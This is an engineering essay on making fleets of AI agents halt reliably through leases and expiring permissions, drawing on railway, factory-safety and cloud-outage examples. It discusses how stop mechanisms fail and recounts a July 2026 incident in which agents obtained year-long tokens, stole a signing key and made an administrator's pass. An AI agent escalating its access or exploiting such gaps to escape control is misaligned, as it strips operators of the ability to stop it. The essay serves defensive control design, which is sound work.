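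The enforcer should send the final acknowledgement and report only what it can establish. A network switch can report that it has disconnected a machine, but not that the agent on it has ended. Disconnection prevents new payments by an agent that pays invoices through another company's service. But it doesn't stop an agent from moving a robot arm controlled directly by the disconnected machine, so somebody has to cut power to the motors without dropping the load.

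The enforcer also has to receive its order. If a partition separates the controller from both the machine and the switch, an ordinary switch leaves the machine connected to everything on that side of the partition.

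## Permission that expires unless renewed

A network switch can detect that it has stopped receiving messages even when a partition keeps a stop command from reaching it. Suppose the controller gives the switch permission to keep a machine connected for 60 seconds and renews that permission every ten seconds. To cut the machine off, the controller stops renewing, and the switch disconnects the machine within about a minute without needing to receive a command.

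An agent's supervisor, a payment service or a chip can work the same way. Each holds an expiring permission to keep going and halts by default when the permission lapses. Losing an ordinary stop command leaves an agent running when it should have halted, but losing a renewal can only cause a false stop, in which the agent halts when it should have kept going. No design can rule out both errors on a network with no limit on delay, and this one allows false stops.

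### Leases

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes such permissions for shared files. When a workstation gets a copy of a file, the file server also grants it a lease of, say, ten seconds. During that time the server won't change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server again. Before changing the file, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If a workstation is unreachable, the server waits for that workstation's lease to expire and then makes the change. A crashed workstation can therefore delay a change by at most ten seconds.

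Gray and Cheriton proposed something closer to a fleet-wide stop for files that almost every workstation used, such as standard commands. The server regularly broadcasts an extension of everyone's leases on these files. To change a file, it leaves that file out of the next extension and waits for the existing leases to expire. It doesn't contact the leaseholders, collect their replies or keep a list of them. A controller could halt 30,000 agents the same way, by no longer broadcasting the extension that lets them run.

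The method also survives a server crash. A restarted server may have no record of the leases it granted, but if it stored the longest term it ever granted, it can wait that long before allowing any changes. Similarly, a controller that restarts during an emergency can wait for the longest permission plus a small margin, after which every recipient that follows the rules will have stopped.

Leases also reduce the number of messages. With a lease term of zero, the holder must ask before every use. On the file traffic that Gray and Cheriton recorded, a ten-second lease cut these checking messages to about a tenth. A script that deletes 1,000 files a second would save far more. An AI agent that both acts and renews once every ten seconds saves no messages, because asking before each action would take just as many, but the lease lets it keep working through a short loss of contact.

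### How long a recipient can keep running

The guarantee depends on when the recipient starts its timer. Suppose the recipient requests a renewal at time *s*, and the controller replies with a permission of length *L*. The recipient counts *L* from *s*. Its clock may run slow, but never slower than 1 − *ρ* times true speed. At time *D* the controller decides to stop the recipient and grants no more permissions.

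1. The controller granted the recipient's last permission no later than *D*. The recipient had already sent the request for it, so *s* is no later than *D* either.
2. By the time the recipient's clock has counted *L* seconds, at most *L*/(1 − *ρ*) true seconds have passed since *s*. The permission has therefore lapsed by *D* + *L*/(1 − *ρ*).
3. The recipient starts no new action after that. If no action takes longer than *a*, everything has ended by *D* + *L*/(1 − *ρ*) + *a*.

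The result does not depend on message delay. Lost, delayed or reordered messages can at worst make the permission lapse sooner. Clock error has little effect. A clock that loses one second in every thousand, which would be very poor for a computer, stretches 60 seconds to 60.06.

A recipient that starts its timer when the reply arrives is no longer guaranteed to stop in time. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) cites an incident at GitHub in which the network held packets for about 90 seconds. Suppose the controller grants 60 seconds at 12:00:00, decides to stop the recipient at 12:00:01, and a similar delay holds the grant until 12:01:30. A recipient that counts from its request will treat the permission as expired, but one that counts from receipt will keep running until 12:02:30. The overrun has no upper limit, since a reply held for a week would still allow a minute of running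 time when it arrived.

The recipient also has to know which request a reply answers, or it could mistake a late reply to an old request for the answer to a new one. Putting a random number in each request and repeating it in the reply solves this.

The controller can instead write an expiry time into the permission, such as "valid until 12:01:00". The recipient's clock then has to agree with the controller's to within a known error, which adds to the stopping time. Gray and Cheriton preferred synchronised clocks but noted that clocks with a known limit on drift are enough if the server sends the lease's duration. They also pointed out that a slow clock at the leaseholder is dangerous, because the holder keeps using a lease that has expired by the server's clock, while a fast one only causes extra traffic. At the controller, a fast clock is the dangerous one, because the controller may announce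 that every agent has halted while some are still working. It should therefore wait an extra margin before announcing the halt.

A recipient should measure *L* with a clock that nobody adjusts. Kleppmann criticises the database Redis for timing expiry with a clock that an administrator or clock-synchronisation software can set backwards. But the usual steady clock on Linux does not advance while the machine is suspended, and an agent in a virtual machine restored from yesterday's snapshot may resume with 40 seconds of permission apparently left. The supervisor should therefore treat every permission as expired after a resume or a restore.

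### Programs that freeze

The bound assumes that no action takes longer than *a*, but on an ordinary computer nobody knows what *a* is. A program can freeze between checking its permission and acting on it. Kleppmann's main example is garbage collection, in which the software running a program halts it to reclaim memory. These pauses are normally brief but have sometimes lasted several minutes. A program can also freeze while it waits for a disk or a busy processor, or because somebody suspended it by mistake. The database HBase used to have a bug involving such freezes.

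Suppose an agent's permission expires at 12:01:00. At 12:00:59 the agent checks, finds one second left, and then freezes for five minutes. At 12:05:59 it resumes and pays an invoice without checking the time again. A second check just before the payment makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, because the agent can freeze between that check and the payment. The bound technically still holds, since the agent began the action in time, but *a* is five minutes. According to Kleppmann, firm limits on such pauses exist mostly in systems like car airbags.

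A separate supervisor that kills the agent at 12:01:00 solves the problem when only the agent has frozen. If the whole machine has frozen, so has the supervisor. A network switch with its own timer keeps counting, but it can't recall a payment order that has already left the machine and is delayed for 90 seconds in someone else's overloaded network.

The service that carries out the action is therefore the dependable place to check. Kleppmann's remedy is the rising number described earlier, which lets a payment service reject requests from an agent that has been replaced. etcd, a database that many systems use to coordinate their machines, includes two small programs that reproduce the fault and the remedy.

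When an agent is stopped but not replaced, nobody issues a higher number. The controller can instead sign an expiry time into each permission, which the agent must attach to every request. The payment that resumes at 12:05:59 carries "valid until 12:01:00", so the service refuses it. This works even if the service has lost contact with the controller, and it relies on the service's clock instead of 1,200 clocks on the agents' machines. Kleppmann argues that the safety of a lock should not depend on any clock. A rule triggered by silence can't meet that standard, because something has to measure how long the silence has lasted.

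### A worked example

This example has 1,200 agents, about as many as found each other on the message board in July 2026. Each agent acts once every ten seconds. Each holds a 60-second permission and asks for a new one every ten seconds. The network loses 1% of messages at random. Actions and round trips take almost no time, and the clocks are accurate.

Together the agents perform 120 actions a second. An agent that renewed just before the controller decided to stop can keep acting for the full 60 seconds, so the fleet can perform at most 7,200 more actions. The average is closer to 6,600, because a typical agent last renewed five seconds before the decision.

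A controller should still send an ordinary stop command. On this network, one copy reaches 99% of the agents almost at once. The other 12 can then take up to six actions each, or 72 in total. If a partition blocks every copy, the limit of 7,200 actions still applies.

Lost messages can stop an agent when nobody has ordered a stop. A renewal takes a request and a reply, and the network loses at least one of them 1.99% of the time. After a successful request at second 0, the agent tries again at seconds 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The request at second 60 comes too late. Five failures in a row therefore cause a false stop, with a probability of 0.0199⁵, or about 3 in a billion. The fleet makes 10.4 million renewal attempts a day, so random loss causes about one false stop a month across all 1,200 agents.

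A two-minute outage causes as many false stops as random packet loss would in about a century. Every agent's permission lapses between 50 and 60 seconds into the outage, so all 1,200 halt. If they keep asking for renewal every ten seconds and resume when they get an answer, each loses 70 seconds, and together they miss 8,400 actions. An engineer who tests the design only by dropping 1% of packets in a laboratory will see almost no false stops and miss this problem.

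It is reasonable to let agents resume by themselves when their permission is renewed, because the new permission authorises them to run. An explicit stop command should instead latch, staying in force until it is explicitly cleared.

### Choosing the length

Lengthening the permission reduces false stops and lets the agents do more after a real one. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Length of permission | Most actions after a decision to stop | False stops from random loss | Longest outage that halts nobody |
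|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2,400 | About 200,000 a day | None |
| 30 seconds | 3,600 | About 4,000 a day | 10 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 7,200 | About 1 a month | 40 seconds |
| 150 seconds | 18,000 | Practically none | 130 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 72,000 | Practically none | 9 minutes 40 seconds |

Each ten seconds added to the permission allows one more failed renewal attempt and cuts false stops from random loss about fiftyfold, so random loss quickly stops being a problem. Renewing more often has the same effect without lengthening the permission. If agents renewed a 60-second permission every five seconds, eleven attempts in a row would have to fail to cause a false stop. That takes 480 messages a second for the whole fleet, which is a small load for a data centre.

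During an outage, no renewal gets through however often the agents request one, so operators must choose between permissions long enough to outlast the outage and false stops. On the Californian network described earlier, the median partition caused by a hardware fault lasted 32 minutes. A permission long enough to outlast it would let these agents perform about 233,000 actions after a decision to stop. Most operators of agents that can do damage would probably prefer the false stops, and would do better to work on adding a second network route and making halts less disruptive.

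An agent's permissions can last for different lengths of time depending on the action. Gray and Cheriton let the server choose a separate term for each file and each client. A controller could likewise grant an hour for drafting documents and 60 seconds for making payments, so that a short outage would pause payments while drafting continued. An operator can set each length according to how much harm that kind of action could do per minute.

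### Who can renew

If one controller renews every permission, its crash halts the whole fleet within a minute. Borg, Google's scheduler, avoids this by leaving jobs running when they are cut off. Adding renewers reduces the risk but makes stopping harder. If an agent needs a grant from any one of three renewers, all three must stop granting before it halts, and one that is cut off from the other two may not receive the stop command. If the agent needs grants from two of the three, it keeps running when one renewer crashes and halts once any two stop granting. In general, if an agent needs *m* of *n* grants, *n* − *m* + 1 renewers must stop granting to halt it.

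An agent must not be able to renew its own permission, because an expiry date does little good if the agent can choose it. OpenAI's timeline of the July incident records that on 9 July agents got the package server Artifactory to issue them access tokens valid for a year. Four days later they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign tokens and made themselves an administrator's pass.

Many services already use credentials that expire after about an hour, and an operator can shorten that period. Other products block an agent's credentials on command. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one such product, the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce-owned MuleSoft. MuleSoft claims that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the command still has to reach whatever checks the credentials, whereas a short-lived credential expires without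 any command.

### Machines that have to stop together

Expiring permissions don't guarantee that two robot arms stop at the same moment. If the arms share a deadline, an extension can still reach one and miss the other, as the two generals proof shows. Separate permissions that each arm renews for itself are no better. After a real decision to stop, both arms halt within *L* of the decision, and so at most *L* apart. But if the network loses only the right arm's renewals, the right arm halts while the left may keep moving for as long as its own renewals get through.

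The arms can halt closer together if each also needs permission from the other. Once one arm halts, it grants no more permission, so the other halts at most *L*/(1 − *ρ*) later. This bound holds even if the network loses every message. If machines keep running when they receive nothing, no protocol on such a network can guarantee that the second machine will ever halt after the first. Treating silence as an order to stop makes it possible to limit the gap between the halts, but it also causes false stops.

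Lost messages can halt the arms often if the gap has to be small. To keep arms moving at half a metre per second within 25 millimetres of each other, ignoring braking, *L* has to be 50 milliseconds. If each arm renews every ten milliseconds and gets its replies in less than that, four failures in a row halt them both. With 1% random loss, this happens about once every nine hours, so connecting the arms with a cable would be sensible.

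### Sharma's 60-second epochs

In the hospital design, secure hardware checks each agent's rules once a minute, which makes it an expiring permission with *L* set to 60 seconds. Sharma calls each 60-second period an epoch. A full check with the outside authority takes 200 milliseconds or more, so the hardware does this once per epoch and in between only compares a short fingerprint of the rules.

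The bound derived above holds only if the hardware counts from when it sent its request and nobody can slow its timer. Sharma removed ordinary clocks from the part of the system that puts rule changes in order, so an attacker can't backdate a change. The 60-second limit still needs a timer, which an attacker would have reason to target.

When the network is working, a new rule that arrives just after a check waits for the next check. For urgent changes, a signed reset signal forces a check immediately and should take effect in under a second. The hardware accepts at most one reset every 30 seconds so that a flood of them can't tie it up. The signal has the same weaknesses as any ordinary stop command, so if an attacker blocks it, the hospital has to rely on the 60-second limit.

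Sharma's headline speed, less than a millisecond to enforce a rule, is a target based on estimates, not a measurement. Sharma also claims to reduce the number of actions taken under outdated rules by five orders of magnitude. That compares one epoch with the 14 days a hospital might need to review a protocol, get committee approval, update its records system and retrain staff, but faster hardware would not speed up the committee's approval.

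Sharma acknowledges that if agents halt on silence, anyone who can keep the network split can keep every agent in the affected area halted. The paper therefore recommends backup routes to the authority that performs the checks.

### Chips that need a licence

Other proposals put the permission in the chips that run AI models. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests a security module that blocks a chip unless it has an up-to-date licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The most immediate use would be to make smuggled chips worthless. Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features, but their makers did not design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimates that leading firms could make the necessary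 improvements with 18 months to four years of work.

James Petrie proposed a quicker version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), ideally as a software update for chips already sold. A signed licence gives each chip an allowance of computing work. The chip counts its work and halts when it exceeds the allowance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler option, in which a chip with an expired licence may keep working at reduced capacity.

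Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed a sturdier design, with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as routing data, that stops without a licence. An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. He chose licences that expire over an "off" signal because a signal can't reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

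The exchange closely resembles a lease. A block generates a random number, the authorising party signs a licence for that number, and the block adds to its allowance. An old licence doesn't match a new number, so nobody can use it twice. Unlike a lease, the allowance counts operations instead of seconds, so it needs no clock and isn't affected by slow clocks or frozen programs. It also has no deadline. A licence that lasts two days at full speed lasts 20 days at a tenth of the speed, and an idle chip can keep its allowance indefinitely if it stays powered, because cutting the power resets the allowance to zero.

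Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or carry the licences in on a storage device. With two-day licences, the 1,200 agents in the example could take up to 20.7 million actions after a decision to stop them. Chip licences therefore suit slow problems such as theft and smuggling, but are poorly suited to stopping a fleet of agents when an attack is already under way. They also concentrate risk in the signing keys. Destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the chips, and a thief who stole the keys could license chips without limit, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together.

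So far this is a design on paper. New chips take years to develop and longer to replace the ones in use.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July incident, OpenAI adopted a default-to-stop rule for its staff. According to its August 2026 report, a model reads the reasoning and actions of other models and raises an alert when it finds something suspicious. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams cannot prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

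The important change is to the burden of proof. Under the new rule, staff probably could not have let ExploitGym keep running after the 27 June alert, because the suspicious activity was real. On 19 July, a pause within half an hour of the alert would have come about two hours before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. But responders only later connected that alert to ExploitGym, so the rule would have been hard to follow until they knew what to pause.

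Half an hour is also a long time for software. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, so a pause may come an hour after the finding even if everyone does their job. The 1,200 agents in the example could perform 432,000 actions in that time.

The rule still depends on somebody answering the page. OpenAI is working on infrastructure that would automatically terminate evaluations if paged staff do not respond within "a short period of time", which it does not specify. Axios reported in September that the company's goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

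Evaluations will still keep running if the monitor goes silent. The 30 minutes start only when an alert goes off, so they never start if the monitor crashes or an agent disables it first. An expiring permission would close this gap if the monitor had to renew it. Each evaluation could run only while the monitor kept reporting that it was working and that no alert had been open for more than 30 minutes. Every fault in the monitor would then halt all the evaluations it covers, including harmless ones.

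## What happened in systems that stop on silence

Railways and factories have relied on default-to-stop rules for decades. Cloud companies and robotaxi operators use similar rules, and some have published accounts of incidents in which those rules stopped systems that should have kept running.

### Train control: permission that runs out in metres

Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a train may go only as far as its current movement authority allows. On lines that use radio, a trackside computer called the Radio Block Centre issues the authority, which ends at a fixed point on the track. The *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019), from the European Transport Workers' Federation, defines this point, the End of Authority, as the location to which the train may move and where its target speed is zero. An onboard computer brakes the train if the driver is going too fast to stop in time.

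A movement authority is a permission that expires after a set distance instead of a set time. Suppose the radio fails just after a train receives an authority for the next 10 km. The train will stop within those 10 km without receiving another message. But if it breaks down after 2 km, it still holds the other 8 km, perhaps for hours. Unless the authority also has a time limit, the centre can't give that track to another train just because the first one has stopped sending messages.

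The End of Authority doesn't help if the danger is closer than that, such as a lorry stuck on a level crossing 4 km ahead. The centre then has to send an emergency stop order, which the European Union Agency for Railways defines in *Emergency stop order* as an order to brake the train with maximum force until it is at a standstill. From 200 km/h, with a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, stopping takes 79 seconds and 2.2 km. If the order takes more than about 32 seconds to arrive, the train will hit the lorry.

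The train acknowledges the order by radio, but in ETCS this confirms only that the train has received the information, according to ERA's *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023). The driver's acknowledgement separately confirms that the driver has taken account of what the display shows. Neither establishes that the train has stopped, so the centre has to wait for the train to report its position and speed. The ETCS specification gives each emergency stop its own number, and the train normally accepts no new authority until the centre has withdrawn every outstanding stop by number. This makes it a latched stop of the kind described earlier.

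If the radio link is down, the emergency stop can't get through, so ETCS also has a timer. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT* defines the timer's setting as the longest the train can go without a safe message from the Radio Block Centre before it reacts. The railway chooses the time and the reaction, which can be emergency braking, ordinary braking or nothing. With a 20-second timer and emergency braking, the train in the example would travel 1.1 km before braking and 3.3 km in total, so it would stop short of the lorry. A railway that chooses no reaction relies on the End of Authority alone.

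The timer measures silence, so it doesn't run out if the network loses one emergency stop while routine messages keep arriving. The centre has to resend the order until the train acknowledges it. Where engineers know the radio doesn't reach, trackside equipment can announce a "radio hole", and the train suspends the timer until it leaves the hole. This prevents a false stop at the same spot every day, but inside the hole, neither an emergency stop from the centre nor the timer can halt the train.

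Somebody also has to decide which trains to stop. *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026), from the EU rail research programme Europe's Rail, describes a scenario in which a signaller marks out an emergency area and stops selected trains. A train far enough away slows to its target speed by the time it reaches the border of the area. Automatic selection of the affected trains is a separate scenario. The researchers have put on hold a milder response to unconfirmed danger, in which trains continue slowly enough for the driver to stop for anything in sight.

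### PROFIsafe: safety signals on an ordinary network

Safety standards once required factories to wire emergency buttons directly to the machines they stopped. PROFIsafe, a protocol first published in 1999, sends the same signals over the network that carries ordinary production data. It has been part of the international standard IEC 61784-3-3 since 2007. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) calls the network a "black channel" because the protocol assumes nothing about the network's speed or error checks. PROFIsafe can run over copper, optical fibre, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

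A safety controller and each of its devices exchange messages in a continuous cycle. Both ends generate the same sequence of 32-bit numbers. The sender includes the current number when calculating each message's checksum but doesn't transmit it, and the receiver verifies the checksum using the number it expects. A repeated, out-of-order or corrupted message therefore fails the check. Because switches can store old messages and release them later, a single bit that alternated between 0 and 1 would not quite have been enough. Each controller-device pair also has its own code name, which is used to detect messages that reach the wrong device.

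The designers calculate that fewer than one dangerous transmission failure per billion hours will get past these checks. That limit is 1% of the failure rate allowed for the whole safety function at the strictest safety level PROFIsafe supports. The calculation covers only accidental errors. An attacker who knew the settings could calculate a valid checksum, so the association requires these networks to be behind firewalls.

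Each device also has a watchdog, a timer that restarts whenever a message with the next number arrives. If the watchdog runs out, the device switches to a safe state, usually by cutting the power. With an ordinary lease, starting the timer on receipt is dangerous because the message may be old. PROFIsafe avoids this danger by exchanging one number at a time. The controller sends message 8 only after the device has answered message 7, so message 8 can't have left before message 7 arrived and restarted the watchdog. If the watchdog is set to 40 milliseconds and message 8 arrives before it runs out, message 8 is at most 40 milliseconds old. The watchdog then runs for another 40 milliseconds, so the device switches to its safe state within 80 milliseconds of the controller sending its last message.

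Machine designers need the worst-case response time to decide where to put protective equipment. Suppose a light curtain, a row of beams that detects a hand, guards a press. ManualsLib's *PROFIsafe response time*, a page from a manual by the engineering company ABB, gives the formula for the safety function response time (SFRT):

SFRT = TWCDT + longest ΔT_WD

The total worst-case delay time (TWCDT) is the sum of the longest normal delays of all parts in the chain. ΔT_WD is a part's watchdog time minus its longest normal delay, which is the extra time that can pass if that part fails. The formula includes only the largest ΔT_WD, on the assumption that at most one part fails at a time.

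In ABB's *AC500-S* (2017), the largest difference between a connection's watchdog time and its longest normal delay is half the watchdog time of the slower of the two network connections. In ManualsLib's *Safety times*, also from an ABB manual, the controller's delay is three times a value the engineer enters. Its table uses 10 milliseconds for that value and shows the effect of two watchdog times.

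| Part | With 40 ms watchdogs | With 200 ms watchdogs |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Connection to the controller | 20 ms | 100 ms |
| Controller | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Connection to the press | 20 ms | 100 ms |
| Press control | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Extra delay if one part fails | 20 ms | 100 ms |
| Worst-case response time | 110 ms | 350 ms |
| Distance a hand travels at 2 m/s | 22 cm | 70 cm |

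The association assumes a hand moves at no more than 2 metres per second, so the light curtain has to be at least 22 centimetres from the press with the shorter watchdogs and 70 centimetres with the longer ones. The time the press takes to stop adds to both distances.

Short watchdog times allow a compact machine but cause more false stops. ABB therefore sets a minimum watchdog time of twice the value entered for the controller. *Why Should the Watchdog Time (F_WD_Time) Not Be More Than 130%* (PS-cE, 2024), a post on a forum for PROFINET engineers, quotes the PROFIsafe standard's recommendation that the watchdog time exceed the sum of the normal delays by no more than 30%. The association warns that frequent false stops may tempt production staff to tamper with a safety function or remove it. Operators whose AI agents keep stopping for no reason will probably be tempted to do the same.

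How fast a system must respond depends on how quickly harm can occur. According to ManualsLib's *Configuring the safety program*, the longest response time must be shorter than the process safety time, which is how long a process can run uncontrolled without becoming dangerous. Operators of AI agents would need a similar figure for each kind of action to tell whether a 60-second permission is short enough.

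After a communication error, PROFIsafe also normally keeps the machine in its safe state until a person acknowledges the fault. This is manageable when one press stops, but a network failure that stops 1,200 machines may require 1,200 acknowledgements.

### Facebook, October 2021: every site cut off at once

Name servers translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Facebook ran them at small sites around the world. If a name server could not reach the company's data centres, it was set to withdraw the route that let the rest of the internet find it. This works well when one site has a fault, because users reach a healthy site instead.

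On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected every Facebook data centre from the company's internal network. The command was meant only to measure the network's capacity, but a bug in a checking tool let it through. Although the name servers were still working, they all lost contact with the data centres and withdrew their routes (Facebook, 2021).

The failure also made the repair harder. Engineers could not use the normal network or the separate emergency network, and many of their internal tools depended on the name servers. They had to go to the data centres, where tight security slowed them. Cloudflare measurements in Martinho and Strickx's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* show that facebook.com was unavailable from about 15:50 to 21:20 UTC, or five and a half hours.

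The withdrawal rule caused only part of the outage. With the data centres disconnected, users who found the right address would still not have reached a working service. Facebook announced no change to the rule. It promised better testing and said it would look for ways to rehearse losing its whole internal network, which its drills had never covered.

Slabbert (2021), writing on a mailing list for network engineers, described a less drastic rule, in which a name server that fails the check stays reachable but at a lower priority. Traffic goes to healthy sites if there are any. If every site fails the check at once, they all keep answering with data that may be out of date.

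It suits name servers to keep working when all the others have lost contact too, but it would be a serious mistake for dangerous agents to do so. When a controller stops a fleet by withholding renewals, every agent loses its permission at about the same time. Agents that did this would therefore keep working when the controller meant them to stop.

A better remedy is to give agents several independent ways to renew. A second network route to the same controller doesn't lengthen the stopping time, because the controller can stop renewing on both routes at once. But both of Facebook's routes were down, so it makes sense to test that a second route is independent by shutting off the first completely, including its name servers and login systems.

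A fleet with a second renewer does take longer to stop. Suppose a local relay renews the agents' 60-second permissions, and can do so for up to 60 seconds after the controller last authorised it. If the controller tries to stop the fleet but can't reach the relay, the relay may keep renewing for up to a minute, and the agents may run for up to a minute after that. For the fleet of 1,200 agents in the earlier example, this doubles the maximum number of actions after a decision to stop, from 7,200 to 14,400.

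To keep agents running through an outage as long as Facebook's, the relay would have to be able to work alone for more than five hours. The agents could then keep running for that long after someone decided to stop them.

### Amazon, October 2025: leases that expired faster than they could be replaced

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual computers through its EC2 service. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and has to check in with that server every few minutes to keep the lease. If the lease expires, the virtual computers already on the server keep running, but EC2 won't start new ones there.

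AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how an outdated check led to an outage in its Northern Virginia region. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, automated software erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. One copy of the software had checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but it was then delayed and overwrote a newer list with its old one. Another copy deleted the old list, which left no addresses. An agent that freezes between checking its permission and acting on it can cause the same kind of error.

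The lease checks depended on DynamoDB, so they failed and the leases slowly expired. Engineers restored the database's address by 2:25 a.m., and the management program began to issue new leases across the region. It had so many servers to process that its attempts timed out before they could finish. Each failure added another attempt to the queue until the program made no progress, a condition AWS calls "congestive collapse".

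Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the management program, which cleared their queues. Every server had a lease by 5:28 a.m. The original fault had lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, and replacing the leases took another three hours. A backlog in the system that connects new virtual computers to the network then delayed full recovery until 1:50 p.m.

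Expired credentials caused an even longer delay in Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service. Automated software tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but EC2 could not start the replacements, so some customers' databases stayed out of service until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October. The response to an expired permission should not depend on a service that may have failed for the same reason.

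Amazon had a similar problem ten years earlier. According to AWSInsider's *AWS Details DynamoDB Outage, Preventive Measures* (2015), a brief network disruption led to an overload in the service that gave DynamoDB's storage servers their data assignments. Customers had trouble for six to eight hours.

A queue can stop making progress when requests expire before the controller answers them. Suppose 1,200 halted agents each request a new permission at the same moment. The controller can issue 60 permissions a second, and each agent gives up and asks again after ten seconds. In the first ten seconds, the controller restarts 600 agents. The other 600 then send new requests, but their old ones are still in the queue. The controller spends the next ten seconds answering the old requests, and the agents discard the answers because those requests have expired. By the time the controller reaches the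 newer requests, they have expired too, so it keeps working at full speed indefinitely without restarting another agent.

If the controller discards requests older than ten seconds, it restarts the whole fleet in 20 seconds. Having agents wait longer after each failure also helps. Automatic retries can also put a heavy load on other companies' systems. Martinho and Strickx report that during Facebook's outage, name services worldwide handled 30 times their usual number of queries, partly because apps kept retrying.

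The other remedy is to stagger the restart. If each agent waits a random time of up to ten minutes before sending its request, the controller receives about two requests a second. This doesn't add to the stopping time, because waiting agents are still halted. But the average wait is five minutes, so the fleet misses about 36,000 actions, compared with 8,400 in the earlier example of a two-minute outage where agents restarted as soon as they could. If the controller can handle more requests a second, the maximum wait can be shorter.

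AWS said it would build tests for lease recovery and limit incoming work according to the length of the queue. It also planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic over many machines, can remove when health checks fail. During the outage, faulty checks had removed working machines from service.

A similar limit on halting agents would reduce the harm from a false stop, but it would greatly slow a real one. Suppose the 1,200 agents are divided at random into ten groups. The first halts after one minute of silence, the second after two, and so on. A 90-second outage would then halt only a tenth of the fleet. But after a decision to stop, the last group would keep working for ten minutes, and the fleet could take up to 39,600 actions instead of 7,200.

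### Waymo, December 2025: cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had driverless taxis all over the city. These taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee for confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that the employees fell behind in answering, and some taxis added to the traffic jams while they waited.

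The blackout that stopped these cars also increased their requests for permission to move, and answers came late because staff could not keep up. Unlike Facebook's name servers, the cars had not necessarily lost their connection. The Voice of San Francisco reports that, according to a Waymo manager, the cars coped well early in the blackout, but requests built up as it continued into the evening.

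Waymo halted the service and resumed it a day later, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The company told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. The number of cars that stalled is still unclear. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company told California regulators only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

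The telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the line 31 times and that emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes. At a later hearing, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move its disabled cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

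Some of the stalled cars were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. Halted agents can block each other too. If one holds a database lock that 50 others need, restarting those 50 first won't help.

Waymo has since changed the rule so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Cars can then cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting a remote check. One message replaces thousands of requests, but remote staff can no longer check each crossing, so the company needs another way to stop a car that misjudges one.

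Another mass halt followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in the road. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it, so it is unclear whether the cars lost contact with a controller. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries. Baidu did not immediately comment, and neither report describes any change to the cars.

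### When halting is dangerous

A car that has halted in the middle lane of a fast road is not in a safe state. For some systems, no immediate halt is safe. An aircraft in flight, for example, has to land first. If a train catches fire in a tunnel, the driver should usually try to drive it out before stopping, because smoke can fill the tunnel within minutes and passengers can escape more easily in the open.

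PROFIsafe allows for devices where cutting the power is not the only possible safe state, such as the fan that ventilates a burner. The controller can send such a device a separate signal that activates the device's preset safe behaviour, and the device reports back when it has done so. Motors can also hold their position under power instead of switching off. If two robot arms carrying a steel beam lose their network connection, holding position is much better than letting go.

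If a system cannot safely halt immediately, engineers can first limit what it does and halt it later. This does not always lengthen the stop. Suppose the agents in the earlier example stop making payments after 30 seconds without a renewal and halt completely after 60. The complete halt takes no longer than before, but random message loss would interrupt payments about 4,000 times a day, as often as it would halt agents with 30-second permissions. Renewing every five seconds would reduce the interruptions to about two a month.

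The agents could instead continue at a reduced rate after their permission expires, for example by taking one action a minute for ten minutes. An outage of a few minutes would then slow the fleet without halting it. But a real stop would take 11 minutes instead of one, and the agents could take 12,000 more actions in that time.

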